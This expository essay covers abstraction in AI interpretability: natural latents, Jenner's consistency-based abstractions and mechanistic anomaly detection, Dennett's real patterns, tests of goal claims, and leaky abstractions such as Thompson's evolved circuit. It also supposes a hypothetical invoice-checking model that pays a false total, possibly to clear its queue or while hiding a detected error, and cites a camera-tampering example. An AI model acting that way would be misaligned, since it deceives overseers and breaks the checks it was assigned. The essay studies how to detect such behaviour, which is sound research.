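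Wentworth accepted much of this, and agreed that the theorems left a large gap about whether small summaries exist. The 2025 theorem addresses the first objection fairly well, since it works for two variables and limits how large the error can be. It doesn't address the second, because it shows what follows if a natural latent exists, but not whether windows have one.

Soares also suspected that once researchers loosen the definition enough to include windows, there will be a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals will determine which of them it uses. The later theorem does not address this guess. Charlie Steiner had already worried that there may be too many similar natural abstractions for the idea to help with alignment. If they are right, an AI system might be able to learn every human concept and still use different ones.

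An observer can't tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, so "dog" fails the redundancy condition if the parts are atoms. Larger parts help only sometimes. One arm of a tiny machine might be in the same position during several quite different activities, so an observer might need to see many parts together to know what the machine was doing. Researchers in the programme agree that strict redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. They would like a condition that applies when most small random samples of an object are enough to identify it. The obvious version fails because someone can construct variables that reveal a fact only in combination, like the bits A and K in the earlier circuit.

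### Where the work stands

Wentworth writes in *The Plan* that work on natural latents took up most of 2023 and 2024. He calls them a "foothold" on the problem, and says one could reasonably argue that they are the only rigorous foothold so far. In 2025 he mainly looked for the next one, and did not yet know what it would be.

Wentworth lists many open problems. Natural latents specify what information to pass from one part of a system to another, but give much less guidance on how to represent it. They may identify the variables in a high-level law, such as pressure and temperature, but not the law that connects them. No one knows how to generate a realistic low-level state efficiently from a high-level one either, even for a small region. He says the study of how networks come to represent their surroundings is still wide open.

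He also wonders why engineers and scientists so often describe systems with diagrams of boxes and lines, and whether this format is natural for all high-level descriptions. One reader suggested that people draw such diagrams because they can't keep track of many interacting causes. Textbooks don't explain why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C, for example, because a diagram of the reasons would have too many arrows to follow. They can explain the computer simulation that calculates the freezing point, because people can follow its structure. If the reader is right, some features of human abstractions come from the limits of human minds, and a system with different limits might have no use for them.

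Another reader objected that "love", "humour" and probably "consciousness" depend on how human minds work, so they may be much less natural for an AI system than for people. This matters because these concepts are close to what people value. The theorem partly supports the objection. Temperature avoids the problem because any two regions of the gas reveal it. For humour, someone would have to find two parts of the world that each reveal whether a joke is funny, and the obvious candidates are two people's reactions. A system that had to predict both reactions would have reason to learn what they have in common, but it might learn only what makes people laugh, without treating that as worth pursuing.

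Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) studies concepts as a problem of storing information. Someone keeping a notebook about many observations may not know which of them they will need later. A good notebook records in one place whatever several observations share, so that they can look up any observation without reading much that is irrelevant to it. For two batches of 500 flips, the notebook would have a one-bit entry for the type of coin and, for each batch, an entry of about 485.5 bits for the remaining details. A reader who wanted only the first batch would need about 486.5 bits, almost exactly what that batch requires by itself.

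Eisenstat shows that if two notebooks about the same observations are both efficient enough, their entries approximately correspond. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem sets stricter conditions on the person's concept and looser ones on the system's, which can be as wasteful as a full copy of the first batch. Eisenstat's condensation requires both to be well organised, but it covers information shared by any group of observations and can measure how close a notebook comes to the ideal when no exact natural latent exists. Training puts some pressure on a network to be efficient, but nobody has shown that this pressure is strong enough for the correspondence to hold.

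## Choosing a level of description for an AI system and seeing when it fails

A company might have a language model check its suppliers' invoices. The model adds up the items on each invoice, compares the sum with the printed total, and either pays the invoice or asks a manager. One day it pays an invoice with a printed total of 508, although the items add up to 408.

An engineer explains that these weights, given this text, assigned the word "pay" a probability of 0.93. A researcher thinks that the model compares only the last two digits of the totals, and both end in 08. The manager thinks that the model wants to get through the queue and treats the check as a formality. All three could be right, because they describe the same event at different levels: as weights, as an algorithm, and as an agent with beliefs and goals.

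| Description | Questions it can answer | What it leaves out | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | What does the model write after this exact text? What if we change this number? | The hardware, and any reason for the answer | Running the calculation and comparing the output |
| Algorithm | Why did it miss this overcharge? Which others will it miss? | Most of the weights, and everything the model does besides checking totals | Swaps between inputs, with controls for flexible maps |
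| Agent | What will it do if the manager takes an hour to reply? Would it hide a mistake? | How the model calculates anything | Correct predictions in new situations where rival explanations predict something else |

The weights are the most complete description, but running them shows what the model does with only one text at a time. If every invoice had just 20 words from a list of 10,000, there would be $10^{80}$ possible invoices, so nobody could find the dangerous ones by trying them all. If the researcher is right, she can immediately describe the dangerous ones as those whose two totals differ by a multiple of 100. Even the weights don't specify how the chip rounds, and two kinds of chip may round the same multiplication differently, which occasionally changes a word in the output.

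The algorithmic description also has levels within it. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general training method that programmers can implement in many ways. Adam, a popular version, specifies how the network's weights change at each step, and a program that runs Adam specifies more. Likewise, the researcher can stop at "compares the last two digits" unless she wants to repair the fault, which also requires knowing where the model stores those digits.

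### Jenner's agenda

Erik Jenner, one of the three reviewers of Wentworth's research, wanted a general theory of descriptions at the algorithmic level. In *Research agenda* (2023), he proposed to work out what all the possible abstractions of a computation are and which are most useful for a given purpose, such as detecting deception.

People can't read an algorithm from a network's weights because there are too many weights and because people are bad at thinking in that format. Rewriting the network as a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, would give people an easier format, but the tree would still be too large for anyone to understand. A researcher therefore has to leave out some information. This could be details of the output, such as everything after the first five digits, or details of how the program produces it, such as which method it uses to sort a list.

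Jenner treats a computation as a memory state $m$ and a function $f$ that turns each state into the next. An abstraction map $A$ keeps part of the state. The abstraction is consistent if there is a simpler step $f'$ such that

$$A(f(m)) = f'(A(m))$$

for every state. This is the two-routes condition from causal abstraction, with a step of the program in place of an intervention.

An abstraction that keeps the whole state satisfies this condition perfectly, and so does one that keeps nothing, but both are useless. To exclude them, Jenner added that an abstraction should be as small as possible and should predict the aspects of the output that somebody cares about. Suppose the company wants to know whether the invoice model is lying when it writes "I have checked the total". The description has to include whether the model made the comparison, what the result was, and what the model told the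 manager, but it can omit how the model adds.

Jenner did not require people to understand the description. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a case where they might not need to. A machine-learning model predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. It might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The pictures could be identical, but the model would presumably produce them in different ways. Mechanistic anomaly detection means looking for inputs on which a model produces its output in an unusual way, even if nobody understands the usual way.

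An abstraction could provide the alarm. A computer would search for $A$ and $f'$ that satisfy the equation on ordinary inputs, then flag any new input on which the two sides differ.

### What became of the agenda

Jenner had left open whether there is always a unique smallest consistent abstraction that contains a given piece of information. In *ejenner's shortform*, he reported that there is. He had written a long proof before noticing that the result is trivial if the information concerns only the output, because the smallest abstraction then finishes the whole calculation inside the map that defines it.

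A program that adds 2, 3 and 4 in order illustrates the problem. Suppose that someone wants to know only whether the answer will be odd:

| Memory state | Map 1: will the final answer be odd? | Map 2: is each number odd or even? |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | Yes | Even, odd, even |
| 5, 4 | Yes | Odd, even |
| 9 | Yes | Odd |

Map 1 is consistent, because its value never changes and the simpler step leaves it as it is. At one bit, it is also as small as possible. But to apply it to the first row, a person has to add the three numbers herself, so she learns nothing about how the program works. Map 2 keeps more information, but anyone can apply it by looking at each number separately, and its steps follow the program's ("even plus odd is odd"). Jenner concluded that the map itself has to be simple. Sutter and colleagues later found the same problem with flexible maps on neural networks.

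Jenner then tried to use abstractions for mechanistic anomaly detection. In a later list of his research mistakes, he wrote that the idea might still have merit, but "I wasted a lot of time on it". He thought he should have been more worried when he couldn't beat simple methods, including versions of his own method with parts removed. He had also spent too long on a software library, and then favoured experiments that were easy to run with it. And he had worked on pure theory without collaborators or good mentorship, when he had only about two and a half years of research experience.

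Erik Jenner has been a research scientist at Google DeepMind since February 2025, according to his profile on the site of MATS, a programme where he has mentored researchers. He works mainly on AI control there, which aims to prevent AI systems from doing serious damage even if they have harmful aims.

The agenda produced a clear statement of the problem, but no detector of deception that outperformed simpler methods. This is one person's experience, and he had moved on before anybody tested the idea thoroughly. He has also suggested another use for definitions like causal abstraction, in which people would decide what counts as a good explanation and AI systems would search for explanations that fit. That could save a lot of work, but it would test the definition severely, because a search that rewards high scores could return a parasite feature as easily as a real one.

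### Dennett's test for a real pattern

The manager's explanation raises an old philosophical question about whether the model really wants to clear the queue or whether this is only a manner of speaking. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) discussed the same question about human beliefs, which he compared to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is not a physical object, but physicists take it seriously because it is useful in calculations. The centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks Dennett ever lost is just as well defined, but no one has any use for it.

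To explain what makes a pattern real, Dennett printed six pictures of 900 dots each. A program had drawn the same five black bars in all of them and then added varying amounts of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "five bars, with the following exceptions" may take far fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anybody can find that description.

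If a fraction $p$ of the dots are wrong, an efficient code for the exceptions takes about

$$900\,\big[-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big]$$

bits. That is 73 bits when 1% of the dots are wrong, 422 when 10% are, and 730 when 25% are. At 50% it reaches 900, so the bars save nothing and the pattern has gone. People often don't need the exceptions at all, and can just say "five bars with 25% noise".

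Several descriptions of the same thing can be real at once. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer errors but works much harder on each prediction. Both get rich, and Jones may get richer because he has time to place more bets. Similarly, the researcher's account of the invoice model may be more accurate, while the manager's lets him decide in a few seconds whether to leave it alone for the afternoon.

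Dennett's largest example is set in the Game of Life. A cell is on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and is otherwise off. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, and people have proved that a general-purpose computer can be built from such parts. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing version would need about $10^{13}$ cells, which would fill a screen 3 kilometres across if each cell were one millimetre wide.

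Such a computer could play chess. An observer who knows only the rule for cells can predict everything on the screen perfectly, but would have to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps to predict one move. An observer who recognises that the computer is playing chess can predict its move by looking for a good one. That prediction can fail, even in a world with no randomness, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the machine mid-game.

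Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the same pattern appears as structures in the brain. Dennett replied that selection can produce orderly behaviour even if the order isn't represented anywhere in the system. For example, birds' wings conform to principles of aerodynamics that aren't represented anywhere in the bird. On Dennett's view, the manager can be right about the model even if no researcher finds a "clear the queue" variable in its activations.

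Dennett's standard seems fine for everyday prediction but too low for safety. "It usually pays" also counts as a real pattern by his definition, but a pattern in past behaviour may not continue. Two models can behave identically for a year and then differ on the first unusual invoice, because different mechanisms produced the same behaviour. If a researcher finds a variable for queue length and shows, by swapping its value, that the model uses it, the manager has a better reason to expect the pattern to last.

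### Goals in a bacterium and a market

Wentworth wants a method for getting from a system's low-level description to its goals, which Dennett's account does without. In the AXRP interview, he gave a simplified account of how *E. coli* follows sugar. A sensor molecule on the cell's surface gains phosphate groups when it detects sugar and loses them at a steady rate. If the sugar concentration stays constant, an adaptation mechanism returns the number of phosphate groups to a baseline, so the number is high while sugar is increasing and low while it is decreasing.

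We can fairly easily find something like a belief here. The number of phosphate groups carries information about the sugar, the cell uses that information, and the information can be wrong. If a chemist attached extra phosphate groups to the sensors of a cell in plain water, the cell should keep swimming as though sugar were increasing.

Goals are harder to find. In ordinary water, the cell's behaviour fits both "reach sugar" and "keep the phosphate number up". Suppose the chemist adds a useless substance that also sets off the sensor, and the cells gather around it. One biologist could conclude that they never wanted sugar, and another that they want sugar but are mistaken about where it is. Behaviour alone can't show which biologist is right, because a strange goal with true beliefs can produce the same actions as a sensible goal with false beliefs.

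The company has this problem with the invoice for 508. The model may aim to keep correct accounts and have missed the difference, or it may have detected the difference and paid anyway. Only the second explanation would make the manager worry about deception. The algorithmic description can help tell them apart. If the activations show that the model compared all the digits, and swaps show that the result of this comparison affects what it writes, an honest mistake becomes much less likely.

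Wentworth's other example is a financial market, where the agent description fails. Traders find it extremely hard to extract free money from a market. According to a family of results called coherence theorems, a system that nobody can exploit should act as if it maximised expected utility, which means choosing whatever has the best average outcome on one fixed scale of value. Wentworth therefore looked for the market's scale of value and found that economists had already proved that even ideal markets need not have one.

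He explained why using the example of a market that starts with 100 shares each of Apple and Google and ends with 150 of each. The market might then exchange the shares one for one or two for one, depending on the trades in between. If those trades enriched people who like Apple, Apple's relative price is higher. The market's preferences therefore depend on the path it took, which violates an implicit assumption of the theorems.

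The agent description could fail for a language model in the same way. The model's willingness to trade speed for accuracy might depend on what it read earlier in the conversation, so that no fixed set of goals fits all its choices. A model can also write as a careful auditor under one set of instructions and as a hurried clerk under another, so the manager would have to say which role his description covers.

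### How to test a claim about goals

The manager's claim is useful only if it predicts something that simpler claims don't. In a made-up test of the claim, the company prepares 100 invoices with false totals and tells the model that the manager takes an hour to reply. It then prepares another 100 and tells the model that the manager replies at once, but that a payment requires ten forms. The model asks the manager about 15 of the first 100 invoices and 80 of the second 100.

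Before the tests, the company writes down how often each explanation predicts that the model will ask. Afterwards it adds up the surprise, in bits, so a lower score means better predictions:

| Explanation | Predicted chance of asking (slow manager, fast manager) | Surprise with slow manager | Surprise with fast manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No idea | 50%, 50% | 100 | 100 |
| It wants correct accounts | 95%, 95% | 368 | 92 |
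| It has a habit of paying | 15%, 15% | 61 | 224 |
| It wants to clear the queue | 10%, 90% | 63 | 79 |

After the first test, the manager has no reason to talk about goals, because a habit predicts the model's actions slightly better. The second test distinguishes the two because a system with a goal should change its actions when something else becomes the quickest way to reach that goal, while a habit should persist. The scores also relate to Dennett's criterion, since a description that leaves fewer bits of surprise allows a shorter record of what the model did.

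A sceptic could still say that the model follows the rule "take whichever option has fewer steps". The company could answer with a third test in which the option with fewer steps is slower. No series of tests excludes every such rule, but each new situation in which the goal correctly predicts the model's behaviour forces the sceptic to make the rule longer, until eventually the goal is the shorter description.

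The choice of test situations matters more than the number of invoices. Another thousand invoices with a slow manager would never have distinguished the habit from the goal. The company should also include the simple explanations from the start, the lesson Jenner drew from his own work.

### How a sound description stops holding

Some descriptions of AI systems were never true, like the nonsensical grammar rule that passed a test with a parasite feature. Others are accurate and pass fair tests but later fail. An abstraction is leaky if the details it leaves out sometimes affect the answers it gives. One commenter on Jenner's *Research agenda* thought a safety result that requires the consistency equation to hold exactly has only a 20% chance of being useful. Jenner agreed that nearly every abstraction people use on neural networks will leak.

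Chance alone can make an abstraction leak. Suppose a logic gate runs on 1 volt and treats anything below 0.5 volts as 0. If the noise on a wire follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 volts, a wire at 0 volts will be misread as 1 about 8 times in $10^{24}$ readings. A chip that takes $10^{18}$ such readings a second would make about one error every day and a half. If an engineer lowered the supply to 0.8 volts to save power, and the cutoff fell to 0.4, the chip would make about 600 errors a second. The gate diagram is the same in both cases, so nobody could predict the change from it.

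Outside interference can also make a description fail. For example, a machine could push all the gas molecules in a cell into one corner that takes up an eighth of the volume. At the same temperature, the pressure in that corner would be eight times as high, but an observer who tracks only the cell's average density would see no change.

Details that never mattered before can also become important on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a researcher studies how the invoice model adds two items and finds a variable that is 1 when a column carries and 0 when it doesn't. Her description passes every swap. With two items, a column adds up to at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so it never carries more than 1. But with three items, a column can add up to 9 + 9 + 9 = 27, which carries 2. Her description was correct for the sums she tested, but its variable can't represent a carry of 2.

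Optimisation is more dangerous than any of these, because it means someone or something is searching for inputs where the description fails. If one possible invoice in a million makes the model pay a false total, a company that tests 1,000 random invoices has a 0.1% chance of finding one. A fraudster who can try ten million is almost certain to find one, and will then send more like it. The error rate was negligible in testing but is nearly 100% on the fraudster's invoices.

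Training is also a search for changes that raise a model's score. When developers train a model further, they keep such changes even if those changes make a researcher's description of the model inaccurate.

### A circuit that used what its diagram left out

A search can come to depend on ignored details without anyone intending it. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit produced by a search rather than designed by a person. Thompson used a chip whose logic gates a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. He used a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's 4,096 cells, which took 1,800 bits to set up.

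The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by giving 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided no clock and no parts outside the chip, and many people thought the task couldn't be done. Each cell responds within about 5 nanoseconds, while one wave of the 1 kHz tone lasts 200,000 times as long.

Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a search loosely modelled on natural selection:

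1. The computer wrote 50 random strings of bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage.
3. It scored the string by the difference between the average voltages for the two tones.
4. It kept the best string and made 49 new ones by combining and altering strings, with higher scorers more likely to be parents. Each new string had about 2.7 random changes.
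5. It repeated this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

A circuit that merely connected the input to the output should have scored zero, but at first it scored higher because the measuring equipment gave slightly different readings for the two tones. The search would have got stuck on these useless circuits, so Thompson scaled the two readings by constants that differ by about 0.7%.

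The best circuit in the first generation gave a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 2,550 the output had waveforms that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. The output looked perfect by generation 3,500, though rare spikes remained until around generation 4,100.

He then tried to find out which cells mattered. Tracing the wires showed that only about half of the cells and connections had any path to the output. He had a program hold cells at a constant 0 or 1, one after another, and keep each change that didn't hurt performance. This left 32 cells that could not be held constant without hurting performance, and some of them had no connected path to the output.

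The logic diagram is the high-level model here, and it gives clear predictions about several changes:

| Change | Prediction from the logic diagram | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hold constant a cell with no path to the output | No effect | Stray pulses or a short delay for some cells, and severe disruption for one |
| Warm the chip from about 31°C to 43°C | No effect | The output for the fast tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts |
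| Cool it to 23.5°C | No effect | The output for the slow tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts |
| Load the same circuit onto another part of the chip | No effect | The score fell by about 7% |

Thompson suspected that the unconnected cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Logic gates are groups of transistors that amplify strongly, so their output voltages normally sit at one extreme or the other, and people can treat them as 0 or 1. The score didn't require the circuit to work this way, so the search kept any arrangement that separated the tones, including ones that depended on continuous voltages, exact timing and interactions between neighbouring cells.

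Engineers usually prevent this behavior by dividing a design into parts, restricting how the parts affect one another, and often using a clock to coordinate them. This is part of why zeros and ones describe an ordinary chip well. Thompson deliberately removed those restrictions and got a circuit that he thought was smaller than a human designer would need.

The comparison with neural networks has a limit. Thompson's search could exploit the chip's physics only because he scored every circuit on the real chip. In a simulation of ideal gates, stray coupling could not have raised any circuit's score. Developers train networks with digital arithmetic, so training can make little use of the hardware's electrical quirks. But it can use any detail of the weights and activations that affects the score, including the small activations and weak connections that a researcher leaves out when she describes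 the network as an algorithm.

As a remedy, Thompson also proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit which relied on the quirks of one chip would score badly. He thought this would probably help but couldn't guarantee it, since no one can test every combination of conditions. In a short experiment, he moved the circuits to another part of the chip, and the search restored perfect performance within 100 generations, which suggested that adapting to new conditions was easy.

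### Signs of a leak

Any one of these signs can have an innocent cause, but each is a reason to test the description again:

- Changing a part that the description omits changes the answer, as with Thompson's unconnected cells.
- Parts that seem irrelevant one at a time turn out to matter together. Thompson's program held several cells constant because each made too little difference to measure, and then found that their combined effect was obvious. A researcher who removes a network's units one by one could make the same mistake.
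- The system's behaviour depends on something that has no place in the description. For the circuit this was temperature. For a language model it might be the layout of an invoice.
- Two systems that fit the same description behave differently, like the same circuit on two parts of one chip.
- The system performs better than the description allows. If the invoice model adds three items correctly although its carry supposedly can't exceed 1, it must be using something else.
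- The list of exceptions keeps growing. By Dennett's measure, the description is worthless once the exceptions take as many bits to record as it saves.
- Somebody has trained the system further, or has had a reason to search for its weaknesses, since the last test. The earlier results then apply to a different model or to different inputs.
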